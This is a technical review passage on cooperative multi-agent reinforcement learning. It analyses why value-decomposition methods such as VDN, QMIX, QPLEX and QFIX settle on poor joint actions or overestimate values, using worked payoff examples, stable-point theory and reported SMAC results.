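Relative overgeneralisation comes from trying an action while teammates choose actions that don't match it. More exploration can fix this in the A-or-B game, but only for small teams. Suppose a VDN team is stuck at all-B and trains only on its current behaviour. With exploration rate ε, each agent plays A with probability ε/2. To make VDN prefer A, ε would have to exceed 0.17 with two agents, 0.55 with three and 0.83 with four. With five or more, no exploration rate is high enough, because even completely random agents play A only half the time.

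A low ε doesn't help agents find all-A either. At ε = 0.1, two agents stuck at all-B try all-A once in 400 steps on average, four agents once in 160,000, and eight agents once in about 26 billion. A higher ε makes all-A more common, but it also makes failed attempts more common, and VDN averages over both.

Mahajan and colleagues also conclude that, for a fixed number of training steps, exploring more lowers QMIX's probability of learning the best action. They derive this from a second theorem, which covers ε-greedy data, but the last step of the proof mistakenly omits a division by a + b. With the division restored, the upper limit on δ is negative at every exploration rate, so the theorem applies to no game. The conclusion can still be true of particular games. For example, a 27-agent VDN team that had settled on all-A in the game above would abandon that choice if ε rose past 0.26.

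Experiments also support this explanation, though none isolates the mechanism. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends a two-agent test of relative overgeneralisation to four agents. In the test, a narrow spike of high reward sits apart from a broad plateau of lower reward. With four agents, QMIX did badly until the researchers lowered its initial ε from the default of 0.3. They suggest this is because agents decide separately whether to explore. With ε at 0.3, the chance that no agent explores on a given step falls from 49% with two agents to 24% with four.

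Hu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that raising the exploration rate did not help QMIX but consistently improved their variant without the monotonicity constraint. This is what one would expect if QMIX's problem were partly how it uses the data. A network that can represent both the 10 for a joint attack and the −12 for a lone one can learn from both. Gupta and colleagues similarly object that rewarding agents for visiting unfamiliar states and actions spreads their behaviour as widely as possible, which pushes a teammate's probability of cooperating towards that of random play.

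In their experiments, a small penalty was enough to make value-decomposition methods fail. Eight agents hunt three prey, and a catch requires at least three agents next to the prey to act at once. A catch gives a reward of 1, and an attempt by only one or two agents gives a penalty of p. With no penalty, QMIX and VDN both solved the task. At p = 0.004, VDN, MAVEN and Weighted QMIX still solved it. At p = 0.008 and above, all of these methods failed, as did QTRAN and QPLEX. A penalty of 0.008 is under 1% of the reward for a catch. *CURO* (2022) also reports that Weighted QMIX and QPLEX overcome relative overgeneralisation to some extent but can fail when it is strong.

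Gupta and colleagues then changed the reward in SMAC, which by default does not penalize a team for losing its own units. When they weighted damage to allies as heavily as damage to enemies, VDN, QMIX, QPLEX and Weighted QMIX failed on many maps, including a battle with eight marines a side that the benchmark classes as easy. At half that weight, VDN and QMIX could still solve nearly all the maps. The number of agents was the same throughout, so the change in reward alone caused the failures.

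UneVEn addresses this problem by training the team on many versions of the task at once, each with different weights on the rewards and penalties. VDN can learn the versions with a small penalty, and the team learns them early. When the agents then act on what they learned there, they attempt catches together far more often, which raises π on the real task. One variant of UneVEn solved the predator-prey task reliably at every penalty up to 0.016. However, the method requires the designer to know which events make up the reward and how much each one counts.

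### Exploring together

MAVEN, Mahajan and colleagues' method, coordinates exploration through a signal, z, that all the agents share for an episode. A high-level policy samples z based on the initial state, and in their experiments z takes one of 16 values. A hypernetwork uses z to change the agents' utilities, so each value of z has its own monotonic joint value function and its own greedy joint action.

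All 16 values of z could still produce the same behaviour, so Mahajan and colleagues train another network to predict z from what the team did, and reward the team for behaviour that makes z easy to predict. The high-level policy learns from whole-episode returns which values of z are worth drawing. In an ablation on one SMAC map, replacing this learned policy with random draws lowered performance, and also removing the reward for distinguishable behaviour lowered it further.

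The A-or-B game shows why a shared signal could help a large team. Suppose the signal z has two equally likely values, and the utilities of all eight agents favour A under one value and B under the other. With ε = 0.1, the team plays all-A in about a third of its episodes, compared with one in 256 under random play. Each value of z has its own utilities, so q is 0.95 in the data gathered under the first value, and VDN still ranks A above B there.

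For this to work, some value of z must initially favour A for every agent. If the agents' initial preferences were independent coin flips for each value of z, the chance that at least one of 16 values favoured A for all eight agents would be about 6%. Shared network parameters make the agents' preferences more alike than that, and the reward for distinct behaviour pushes the team to try new things, so the real odds may be better. But as Gupta and colleagues point out, nothing in MAVEN specifically aims at the best joint action.

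The clearest evidence for MAVEN comes from the ten-step game, where it reached a return of 13 and QMIX reached 10. The first joint action determines which of these returns the team can reach, but the reward that separates them comes only at the end. An agent that explores step by step stays on the right path only by chance, whereas a signal that lasts the whole episode can keep the team on it.

Gupta and colleagues reran this game for 35,000 steps, about a third as long as the original runs. Except for UneVEn, the methods they tested, including MAVEN, often settled on the worse first action and rarely reached the best return. The shorter run may explain some of the disagreement. Both sets of runs used two agents, so they don't test how well the shared signal works in larger teams.

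Retaining several behaviours also helps when the task changes. Mahajan and colleagues built a StarCraft map in which two marines could reach an enemy through a short or a long corridor, then closed the short one after five million steps. MAVEN switched to the long corridor, but QMIX did not recover.

### Keeping several joint actions alive

Jo, Lee and Han (2026) start from a similar weakness in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A learner that keeps track of only its current best joint action has few alternatives to try when its estimates change. They demonstrate this with a two-agent game in which the payoffs are 8 for (A, A), 7 for (B, B) and 6 for (C, C). After the methods had converged, they swapped the payoffs of (A, A) and (C, C). QMIX failed both before and after the swap, and Weighted QMIX did not switch to (C, C) when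 it became the best joint action.

The S2Q method trains an unconstrained value function Q̂* as Weighted QMIX does, along with several monotonic value functions. The first is the usual Q_tot, which is trained to find the best joint action. The next is trained on the same targets, except that the value of the joint action already found is lowered so that a different one has the highest value. A third is trained with the values of both earlier choices lowered. In the payoff example, the three functions select (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C), so (C, C) is already among the team's candidates when the payoffs change.

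Jo and colleagues prove that, if the push is strong enough, these functions pick out exactly the best, second-best and third-best joint actions of Q̂*. The proof assumes that each function fits its modified targets without error. But the functions use QMIX's monotonic mixing network, which cannot fit non-monotonic payoffs without error, so the guarantee does not cover the games that motivate the method.

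During training, S2Q usually explores by having the team play one of the stored joint actions, choosing those with higher Q̂* values more often. The team then doesn't have to wait for n agents to find the same plan separately. All the agents must pick the same stored joint action at the same time, but they observe different things, so S2Q lets them communicate. A network combines all their histories into a shared summary, which the agents use to make the same choice. After training, they act on the first value function alone and need no communication.

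The experiments used five random seeds on each of six SMAC maps, which had 5 to 27 allied units. The average win rates show which parts of the method matter.

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| S2Q with the exact choice probabilities | 77.5% |
| S2Q | 73.4% |
| S2Q without Weighted QMIX's unconstrained value function | 70.6% |
| S2Q acting only on its first value function | 55.2% |
| S2Q choosing among stored actions at random | 48.1% |
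| S2Q with each agent choosing separately | 46.2% |
| QMIX | 43.9% |

Letting each agent choose separately removes nearly all of the gain. If three stored actions were equally likely, five agents choosing separately would all pick the same one only once in 81 steps on average, and 27 agents would almost never do so. Removing the unconstrained value function reduces performance by less than three points. The improvement seems to come mainly from exploring as a team.

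Storing more actions helps only up to a point. On a map with six allied units, performance was best with three value functions and fell with four, which Jo and colleagues attribute to greater variance in learning. Three stored actions are a tiny share of the joint actions available to a large team, and S2Q can return only to joint actions it has already found. The win rates are averages over maps that differ in unit types, terrain and enemy numbers as well as team size, so it is unclear from them whether S2Q's advantage grows or shrinks with team size.

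## How QPLEX represents more and can still settle on a poor joint action

QMIX's mixing network can represent only payoff tables in which each agent's actions rank in the same order whatever the other agents do. IGM constrains only which joint action ranks first and leaves the order of the others open. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) introduced a mixing network that uses all of this freedom.

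### Splitting and recombining the utilities

QPLEX starts from one utility per agent, as VDN and QMIX do, and builds Q_tot in three steps. It first splits each utility into a state value, V_i, which is the utility of the agent's best action, and an advantage, A_i, which is how far each action falls short of that:

V_i = max Q_i, A_i = Q_i − V_i

If a hunter's utilities are 4, 1 and 0, his state value is 4 and his advantages are 0, −3 and −4. An advantage is never positive, and it is zero only for a best action.

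Next, a network that has access to the true state or to all the agents' histories multiplies V_i and A_i by a positive weight w_i(h) and adds an offset b_i(h) to V_i. The size of an agent's contribution can then depend on information the agent lacks, but the agent's ranking of its actions stays the same.

The last step adds everything up, with a second positive weight, λ_i, on each advantage:

Q_tot(h, a) = Σ V_i(h) + Σ λ_i(h, a) A_i(h, a_i)

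The weight λ_i depends on the whole joint action, whereas QMIX's mixing weights depend only on the state. If every λ_i were 1, Q_tot would be a VDN-style sum of the rescaled utilities.

IGM follows. When every agent takes its best action, all the advantages are zero and Q_tot equals the sum of the state values. Any other joint action includes at least one negative advantage, and multiplying it by a positive weight keeps it negative, so Q_tot is lower.

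The payoff table from Tao and colleagues in which (A, A) has a payoff of 8 shows what the weights contribute. Suppose each agent has a utility of 4 for A and 3 for both B and C, and the rescaling changes nothing. The state values then add up to 8, and each agent that does not play A has an advantage of −1. With these values, the weights below reproduce the table exactly.

| Joint action | Payoff | Agents not playing A | Weight λ for each of them |
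|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 8 | 0 | any |
| (A, B), (A, C), (B, A), (C, A) | −12 | 1 | 20 |
| (B, B) | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| (C, C) | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (B, C), (C, B) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The same recipe works for any joint value and utilities that satisfy IGM. If a joint action is not the best one, its joint advantage (its value minus the maximum) is negative, and by IGM at least one agent must be taking an action that is not its best. The recipe divides the joint advantage equally among those agents and sets each one's λ_i to its share divided by its own advantage. Both numbers are negative, so the weight is positive. QPLEX can therefore represent every function that satisfies IGM, provided its networks are large enough to produce the required weights.

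Wang and colleagues' proof divides the shortfall by the number of agents in the team, which is too large if some agents are taking their best action. For (A, B), it would give a weight of 10 and a value of −2 instead of −12. Dividing by the number of agents not taking their best action fixes the proof. Baisero and colleagues found another mistake, in the conditions that the proof treats as equivalent to IGM. Those conditions allow a case in which both agents are indifferent between two actions but the joint value is lower when they choose differently. QPLEX's formula never produces this case, so the mistake doesn't affect the method.

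Ties are a minor exception. In the game that gives a reward of 1 for matching actions, QPLEX must assign one of the two matching pairs a slightly lower value than the other, although the gap can be arbitrarily small.

### Results on payoff tables

Wang and colleagues tested QPLEX on a game from the QTRAN paper by Son and colleagues, which has the same payoffs of 8 and −12 but gives 0 for every other joint action. All nine joint actions appeared equally often in the data, so exploration did not affect the results. QPLEX learned a value of 8.0 for (A, A), between −12.2 and −12.1 for the four joint actions with a payoff of −12, and 0 for the rest. For (A, A), QMIX learned a value of −8.0 and VDN learned −6.2.

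Another version of the game raises the payoffs of (B, B) and (C, C) to 6. This makes it harder because the average reward for playing B or C against a random teammate rises from −4 to −2, while the average for A stays at −5.33. QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX found (A, A), but VDN and QMIX did not. QPLEX also converged in the two-state task where VDN's values grow without limit under uniformly random data.

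These results show that the restricted form of Q_tot is a cause of failure and that removing the restriction can fix it. QPLEX may still miss the best joint action, because a network that can represent the right values still has to reach them by gradient descent, which changes its parameters in small steps that each reduce the error.

### How a team gets stuck with an exact fit available

In the earlier table with payoffs of 8, 5 and 3, IGM keeps Q_tot for (A, A) from exceeding Q_tot for (C, C) as long as both agents rank C first. The closest fit under this constraint gives both pairs a value of 6.5, halfway between their payoffs of 8 and 5, and matches the other seven payoffs exactly. Its total squared error is 4.5 if all pairs are equally common, although another setting of the same network has an error of 0.

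Small steps do not lead from one to the other. Both agents have negative advantages for A, so Q_tot for (A, A) can approach 6.5 only if the two weights for that pair shrink towards zero. The error on (A, A) affects the utility of A only through those weights, so once they are close to zero, the payoff of 8 has almost no effect on how either agent ranks its actions, and both keep playing C.

QPLEX can settle on a poor joint action even in the button game, where two agents earn 1 only if both press. QMIX can represent this game exactly, and with uniformly random data VDN learns to rank pressing first wherever training starts. But if both of QPLEX's agents start out preferring not to press, the network can value "both press" and "neither presses" at 0.5 each, fit the other two pairs exactly, and stop improving. QPLEX fits each joint action using separate weights, and these weights can also stop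 "both press", the only joint action that would correct the agents, from influencing their preferences.

Wang and colleagues' implementation changes this calculation by blocking the part of the gradient that passes through the weighted advantages. An error on any joint action then moves the utilities as it would in VDN, however small the weights are. In the stuck position above, the error on (A, A) would raise both agents' utilities for A, and the error on (C, C) would lower their utilities for C. If Wang and colleagues also blocked this gradient in the payoff games, that may explain how QPLEX found (A, A) in the harder one. They justify the blocking only as a way to stabilise training, and Baisero and colleagues write that the reason it helps is not fully understood.

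The device has no effect on joint actions that the team never tries. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, five agents that prefer C would all play A only once in 24.3 million steps on average. Longer exploration helped on the predator-prey task from the Weighted QMIX paper. Wang and colleagues lowered ε over a million steps instead of the 50,000 they used on SMAC, and QPLEX solved the task, which Rashid and colleagues had seen it fail. QMIX also solved it with the longer exploration, but needed more data.

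### Training as a sequence of greedy joint actions

Tao and colleagues built a general theory of these stuck positions. They start by observing that part of the training loss depends on the team's current greedy joint action but receives no gradient. In ε-greedy training, for example, this action determines how often each joint action appears in the data. In Weighted QMIX it also determines the weights on the errors, and in QPLEX it determines which utilities serve as state values.

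They therefore treat training as a discrete dynamical system whose state is the greedy joint action. Each fit of Q_tot holds the current greedy joint action fixed in the loss and produces a new greedy joint action, which changes the loss for the next fit. In their example for Weighted QMIX, the team starts at (A, C), moves to (C, C), then reaches (A, A) and stays there.

A joint action is a stable point if it passes the following test:

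1. Assume that it is the greedy joint action, and compute every part of the loss that depends on this.
2. Minimise the loss.
3. Check whether the greedy joint action of the result is the one assumed at the start.

Several solutions may have the same minimal loss. A joint action is strongly stable if all of them reproduce it and weakly stable if only some do, in which case training may move away from it.

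QPLEX needs a different second step because an exact fit is always the global minimum of its loss. Tao and colleagues look for points where gradient descent stops. At such a point, the gradient is zero for every utility and every weight, except that a weight already at zero may have a gradient that would push it below zero. The point with (A, A) and (C, C) both at 6.5 meets these conditions. So does one in which both agents prefer B, with (A, A) and (B, B) both at 5.5 and a total squared error of 12.5.

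Their appendix gives two payoff games with this problem. In the first, QPLEX has three stable points, and only one is optimal. In the second, QPLEX has two suboptimal stable points, although QMIX easily finds the best joint action. Both examples assume uniformly random data and a gradient that passes through the weights. The published implementation blocks that gradient, so it may escape from some of these points.

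ResQ, a 2022 method by Shen and colleagues, has the opposite weakness. It adds a correction that is never positive to a monotonic function, and switches the correction off for the current greedy joint action. Tao and colleagues prove that only an optimal joint action can be stable under ResQ. ResQ can always fit the joint action values exactly, and an exact fit would rank the best joint action above any worse one, so a suboptimal joint action could not stay greedy.

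But the best joint action is only weakly stable. Suppose the team has found (A, A) in the table above. The monotonic part can take the value 8 everywhere except for a 9 at (B, C), and the correction can lower every pair except (A, A) to its true payoff. This fit is exact, so no other solution has a lower loss. However, the agents choose actions using the monotonic part, so they switch to (B, C), which pays 0.

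| Method | Is the best joint action stable? | Can a worse joint action be stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted QMIX | Not always | Yes |
| QPLEX | Yes | Yes |
| ResQ | Only weakly | No |

A method can guarantee the best joint policy from any starting point only if the best joint action is strongly stable and no other joint action is stable at all. None of the three methods meets this condition.

### The earlier proof about local minima

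Ye, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* that methods like QPLEX can fail to reach the optimum. Their proof applies to any value-decomposition method that can represent every IGM function, including the choice of which joint action the agents' utilities favour when several tie.

For any joint action in a one-step game, exactly one table of values is closest to the true payoffs among all tables in which that action has the highest value (possibly tied). QPLEX can represent this table with utilities that strictly prefer that joint action. A small change to the parameters preserves those strict preferences, so every nearby setting also gives that joint action the highest value, and none can fit the payoffs better. The original setting is therefore a local minimum of the loss.

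The same argument applies to any joint action, so each one has such a minimum. In the table above, even (A, B), with a payoff of −12, has one. At that minimum, Q_tot is 1 for (A, B) and for the three pairs with positive payoffs, and it equals the payoff for the remaining pairs. The total squared error is 238. With eight agents and six actions each, a game with a single best joint action has 1,679,615 suboptimal minima of this kind.

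That number grows exponentially with team size, but it is weak evidence of how often a team gets stuck. The theorem considers training that starts exactly at one of the minima, where the gradient is zero, and does not show how wide a range of starting points leads to each one. Tao and colleagues list only three stable points in their first QPLEX example, fewer than this construction implies, and they do not measure that range either.

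Ye and colleagues prove a stronger result for multi-agent policy-gradient methods, the family that includes MAPPO: training can converge to a suboptimal policy from a whole region of starting points. In their example, two players each choose one of three actions. If they choose the same action, the team's reward is 10, 5 or 1, depending on the action, and if they choose different actions, it is −30. When both always choose the action with reward 5, small steps towards the best joint policy lower the average reward. If each player moves 1% of its probability to the action with reward 10, they match on that action only once in 10,000 plays and mismatch almost 2% of the time, so the average falls from 5 to 4.31.

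For QPLEX with the blocked gradient, Ye and colleagues rely on examples. In one, two agents each choose A or B, and the game pays −20 for (A, A), 10 for (A, B) and (B, A), and 9 for (B, B). They report that QPLEX is likely to start at (B, B), and that its value estimates then hover around 9.67 for the three good pairs and −20 for (A, A). The blocked gradient pushes both agents towards A, since each of the pairs worth 10 contains one A. If both switched, they would get −20. Only one agent should switch, but the errors give both the same signal.

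The loss here is small, at 1 point out of 10. In a harder test, Ye and colleagues combined ten payoff games, each with two agents and five actions per agent. Five of the games were random, and five had equilibria designed to trap the learner. The agents were told which game they were in, and the best joint action always paid 10. QPLEX did not solve all ten games, and neither did VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAPPO or HAPPO, a variant of MAPPO that updates the agents one at a time.

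The paper's own method solved all ten. During training the agents choose in turn, and each sees the choices made before its own, so the team acts as a single agent that makes n decisions in a row. If the first agent plays A in the table with the 8, the second can learn to answer with A, and the first then learns that A leads to 8. The method then trains separate policies to imitate the result. It keeps the single-agent algorithm's optimality guarantee when every agent sees the full state, but not in general when agents see different things. Choosing in turn also makes each sequence of decisions n times longer, so some algorithms may need more data.

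Ye and colleagues analyze the loss around a fixed greedy joint action, which lets them cover every complete method with one proof. Tao and colleagues object that a local analysis misses the jumps in the loss that occur when the greedy joint action changes. Their system follows these jumps and also applies to incomplete methods such as Weighted QMIX. However, it assumes that training finishes fitting Q_tot before the next jump, while a real team's greedy joint action can change at any time.

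### A weight for every joint action

QPLEX's completeness also has a practical drawback, because the network must produce n weights for each of the k^n joint actions at a given history. A large team tries only a small share of these actions, so the network has to infer the weights for the rest.

Wang and colleagues produce the weights with multi-head attention, in which several heads each compute their own weighting and the network adds up the results. In the harder payoff game, a module with three layers and ten heads learned faster than smaller ones, because the task requires values precise enough to distinguish a payoff of 8 from one of 6. On StarCraft tasks with 2 to 27 agents, they used one layer and four heads. Using ten heads made no difference, and adding a second layer slightly slowed learning, which they attribute to the extra parameters needing more samples to train.

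The proof of completeness assumes the networks can be as large as necessary, so it does not apply to QPLEX's small attention module. Wang and colleagues got similar results on StarCraft when they replaced the attention with a one-layer network, so those tasks evidently do not need very precise weights. The experiments therefore leave open whether QPLEX could learn suitable weights for a large team in a task with strongly non-monotonic payoffs.

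Baisero and colleagues note that common implementations of QPLEX compute the weights from the state and the joint action, without the agents' histories. With this further restriction, QPLEX still satisfies IGM but can no longer represent every IGM function in a partially observable task.

### Clipping the payoffs in several rounds

Tao and colleagues propose to make bad joint actions unstable one after another, instead of looking for a loss with a single stable point. Their method, multi-round value factorization (MRVF), keeps a monotonic mixing network and trains a separate unconstrained network, Q̂, to estimate the true joint values. The first round fits Q_tot to Q̂ as Weighted QMIX does, but without the weights. Each later round fits Q_tot to the improvement over the previous round's greedy joint action, a′, and replaces negative improvements with zero:

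target(a) = max( Q̂(a) − Q̂(a′), 0 )

On the table with payoffs of 8, 5 and 3, the first round selects (C, C), as the idealised QMIX does. Subtracting 5 and clipping negative results to 0 leaves a target of 3 for (A, A) and 0 for every other pair, including the four with a payoff of −12. A monotonic function fits these targets exactly, so the second round selects (A, A). In the third round every target is 0, so any joint action could be selected. The method therefore stops once Q̂ no longer rises and keeps the previous round's choice.

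This relies on a theorem about the idealised QMIX. The theorem assumes that the data mostly contain the greedy joint action and otherwise a uniformly random one. If exploration is rare enough, a joint action with the lowest target is never a stable point. A table that is flat except for one raised cell is monotonic, so QMIX can represent it, and it fits the data better than any table that ranks a lowest-target action first. Clipping gives the lowest target to every joint action that is no better than the previous round's choice, so a new round can settle only on a better one. If every round settles and Q̂ is accurate, enough rounds must reach the best joint action.

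In principle the number of rounds could be as large as the number of joint actions, but Tao and colleagues use three. Clipping also doesn't help if the team has hardly ever tried the best joint action, because Q̂ then has little data to learn its value from. In an ablation on random payoff games and a predator-prey task, extra rounds did worse without clipping than with it, so the gain there does not come only from the agents' additional information.

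The agents need considerable additional information. In each round, every agent receives the whole team's choice from the previous round, and Q̂, which takes all the agents' histories and often the true state as input, determines when to stop. These rounds also take place after training, so the agents have to communicate and share a central network while they act. Tao and colleagues themselves compare the method to multi-round communication. The method addresses suboptimal stable points by giving up the separate execution that IGM was meant to allow.

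### A simpler complete construction

QFIX, which Baisero and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses a different problem, the complexity of QPLEX's mixing network. They observe that IGM holds exactly when the joint advantage is zero if every agent's advantage is zero, and negative otherwise. One positive weight per joint action is then enough:

Q_tot(h, a) = w(h, a) f(A_1, ..., A_n) + b(h)

Here f can be any function that is zero when all the advantages are zero and negative otherwise, such as their sum. The constant b(h) is the highest joint value, and w(h, a) scales each shortfall to the required size. In the worked table for QPLEX, the two agents' weights were equal in every row, so a single weight per row (20, 2.5, 1.5 or 4) would have produced the same values.

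QFIX can also use the joint advantage from VDN or QMIX as f and rescale it, which makes either method complete. The version that worked best adds a correction to the original Q_tot and, like QPLEX, blocks the gradient through the advantages.

Baisero and colleagues compared the methods on SMACv2 with 5, 10 and 20 units a side. The parameter counts below are for the mixing networks on the maps with units from Protoss, one of the game's three races.

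| Mixing network | 5 units | 10 units | 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 38,000 | 83,000 | 201,000 |
| QPLEX | 135,000 | 326,000 | 882,000 |
| QFIX built on VDN | 20,000 | 50,000 | 138,000 |

QFIX's network is six to seven times smaller than QPLEX's at every size, but both grow at about the same rate. Over nine scenarios with five runs each, QFIX outperformed VDN and QMIX and matched or slightly outperformed QPLEX. QPLEX's training was unstable in one 5-unit and one 10-unit scenario, but it did very well in all three 20-unit scenarios, so its difficulties did not increase with team size. All these versions computed their weights from the state alone, so none was fully complete, and the gains over VDN and QMIX show the value of a more flexible Q_tot rather than of completeness.

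QFIX does not remove suboptimal stable points. The proof by Ye and colleagues applies to any complete construction, and a QFIX team that prefers C on the table with payoffs of 8, 5 and 3 can also shrink the weight for (A, A) towards zero and value both pairs at 6.5. Baisero and colleagues acknowledge that completeness removes one source of suboptimality, but that the quality of the final joint policy still depends on how training proceeds.

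## Learning errors that add up across agents

The targets in Q-learning come from the learner's own earlier estimates, so an error in one round of training can carry over into the next.

### Overestimation from taking the maximum

Suppose an agent has five actions that are all worth 0, and its estimate of each action's value has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the five averages 1.16, because the highest estimate is usually one with a positive error. VDN's target adds up every agent's highest utility, so it also adds up these errors. The total bias is about 2.3 for two agents and 31 for 27 agents.

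These figures are for equally good actions. If one action's true value is 3 higher than that of each of the other four, the bias falls to about 0.03 per agent, because the noise rarely changes which action has the highest estimated value.

The bias does harm when it differs between the outcomes being compared. If it is the same in every state, it raises all the targets equally and does not change the ranking of joint actions. Suppose a team can end the episode now for a reward of 20, or continue without a reward to a state worth 10 in which all five actions are equally good for every agent. With γ = 0.99, continuing is worth 9.9. Ending the episode has no next state, so its estimate has no bias, but the estimate for continuing rises with each added agent. With nine agents it reaches 20.3, and the team wrongly continues. If the rewards grew in proportion to team size, the number of agents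 would not affect this choice.

How fast the bias grows depends on how the mixing weights change as agents join. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates a proof by Gan, Zhang and Tan (2021) that assumes every utility has independent noise of the same size. If raising a utility by 1 raises Q_tot by at least l and at most L, the target's bias with n agents is between l × n and L × n times the bias of one agent. (The lower limit should also include the discount factor, which the published version omits.) In VDN, l and L are both 1, so the bias grows linearly with n. The result is weaker for QMIX, because its mixing weights may shrink as the team grows. If each utility had a weight of 1/n, Q_tot would be an average and the bias would not grow at all.

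*QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the bias is at most σ√(2n ln k) for n agents with k actions each, assuming normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ on the value of each joint action. For a fixed σ, this limit grows with the square root of the team size. With σ = 1, five actions and 27 agents, it is 9.3. The figure of 31 is consistent with this result, because 27 utilities with a noise of 1 each give Q_tot a noise of 5.2, which raises the limit to 48. The bias grows linearly with team size if the noise in each utility stays the same as agents join, and with the square root of team size if the noise in Q_tot stays the same. Neither proof shows which happens in training.

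### What happened to QMIX's values

In *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021) measured overestimation bias in a task where three predators chase a faster prey. QMIX's value estimates kept growing and its performance collapsed, even though it already used double Q-learning, a standard remedy in which the current network picks the next joint action and an older copy of that network evaluates it.

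The agents' utilities and the mixing network's slopes both kept rising, and larger slopes magnify the errors in the utilities. Taking the lower of two estimates for each utility slowed the growth of the utilities but not of the slopes. Penalising large slopes held them down early in training, but the utilities then grew faster. Combining the two remedies failed too. The rising slopes also weaken the linear-growth proof, which assumes a fixed upper limit L on the slopes.

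Yang and colleagues calculate the effect of one update toward a biased target. If the target is too high by Δ, a gradient step with learning rate α raises each utility by 2αΔ times the slope of Q_tot with respect to that utility, and raises Q_tot by about 2αΔ times the sum of the squared slopes. In VDN every slope is 1, so with α = 0.01, Q_tot moves 4% of the way to the target with two agents and 54% with 27. Q_tot therefore moves toward a biased target faster in a larger team, but it also moves toward an accurate one faster. It overshoots the target only if 2α times the sum of squared slopes exceeds 1, which at this learning rate takes more than 50 VDN agents. The calculation assumes that training adjusts the utilities directly, which is a simplification when neural networks compute them.

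Pan and colleagues stabilised QMIX by penalising values that differed from the return the team received. They also replaced the maximum in the target with a weighted average over the greedy joint action and the joint actions that differ from it in one agent's action. This set grows linearly with team size, and the change raised training time only from 4.8 to 5.2 hours. Without these changes, Weighted QMIX overestimated values as badly as QMIX, and VDN, QTRAN and QPLEX also had large biases. MADDPG overestimated too, although its critic does not decompose the joint value, so value decomposition is not the only cause of overestimation.

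Yang and colleagues found severe overestimation in QMIX on three small particle tasks and four noisy SMAC maps. Among the particle tasks, it was worst in the one with two cooperating agents; the other two had three and four. The tasks differ in other ways, but the result shows that a smaller team can have a larger bias than a bigger one.

Li and colleagues also average over joint actions that differ from the greedy one in one agent's action, but give more weight to changes with similar effects. They measured a growing positive bias in QMIX on several SMAC maps, and their method reduced this bias. The table gives median final win rates over five runs.

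| SMAC map | Allied units | QMIX | QMIX with QSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| 2s3z | 5 | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| 3s5z | 8 | 90.2% | 96.5% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 | 69.4% | 96.6% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 15.0% | 57.1% |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 76.0% | 97.9% |
| MMM2 | 10 | 38.3% | 75.6% |

The three maps with eight units gained 6, 27 and 42 points, so the gain depends on more than the number of agents. Linear growth with team size is proved for VDN under fixed noise, but none of these experiments varies the number of agents within a task to measure it.

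Averaging over neighbouring joint actions can also harm coordination. In the hunters' game, an equal-weight average over the joint attack (10) and its four neighbours (−12 each) gives the situation a value of −7.6, so a team deciding whether to corner the prey would learn to stay away. Weighting the average by similarity can reduce this effect. SMAC's default reward has no comparable penalty, so the gains there do not show whether averaging causes this problem.

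### Values that diverge without noise

Values can also grow without limit when there is no noise. Wang and colleagues showed VDN diverging on a two-state task in which two agents each choose A or B. In the first state, the team earns 1 if both play A and nothing otherwise. The team stays there unless both play B, which sends it permanently to a second state with no rewards. With γ = 0.99, the first state is worth 100.

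Suppose VDN starts from that correct value and trains on uniformly random data.

| Joint action in the first state | Target | VDN's closest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 100 | 124.5 |
| One plays A | 99 | 74.5 |
| Neither plays A | 0 | 24.5 |

A sum of per-agent values cannot fit these targets, because the first agent to choose A adds 99 and the second adds only 1. The closest sum values the best joint action at 124.5 instead of 100. The next round of targets uses this inflated value, which raises the estimate to 154.8. Each round multiplies the value by 1.25γ, so it diverges for any γ above 0.8. VDN still ranks A first, so the policy stays optimal in this task despite the diverging values. In a task with more states, the inflated values would distort comparisons with other states.

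Wang and colleagues found that QMIX also diverges on this task when exploration is fully random, even though the targets are monotonic. This is probably because QMIX's mixing network uses an exponential linear unit, whose slope never falls as its input rises. With non-negative weights and one hidden layer, the network can make two agents' good actions worth more together than the sum of their separate values, but not less. Here the second A adds almost nothing, so the closest QMIX can get to the targets is the same sum as VDN.

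Like QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX converged on the task. Wang and colleagues prove that a method that can represent every IGM function converges to the optimal values if each update finds the exact best fit, the data cover every joint action, and each observation reveals the state. The proof holds for any number of agents, but it does not cover gradient descent, which can stop at the suboptimal points described for QPLEX.

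### How much exploration VDN tolerates

VDN also converges on this task if its data come from its own nearly greedy behaviour. With ε = 0.1, both agents play B on average only once in 400 steps, so the target of 0 hardly affects the fit. Under the closed form for VDN's utilities, each round multiplies the value by γ(1 + ε²/4), which is below 1 if ε is below 0.20. The value settles at 133 for ε = 0.1 and at 100.2 for ε = 0.01, so VDN can converge to an inaccurate value.

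Extending the task to n agents shows the effect of team size. Suppose the agents earn 1 if everyone plays A, and leave the first state if at least two play B. VDN's values then converge only if ε is below 0.20 with two agents, 0.068 with five and 0.033 with ten. At ε = 0.05, a common final setting on SMAC, the ten-agent team's values would diverge. But the effect of team size depends on how many agents must play B for the team to leave. If all of them had to, a larger team could explore more without diverging.

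Wang and colleagues prove a local guarantee for VDN that requires a much smaller ε. The limit on ε shrinks exponentially with team size. With two actions per agent, it is over a million times smaller for ten agents than for two. This condition is sufficient, so it does not show that large teams need so little exploration. In the extended task, the actual limit falls much more slowly.

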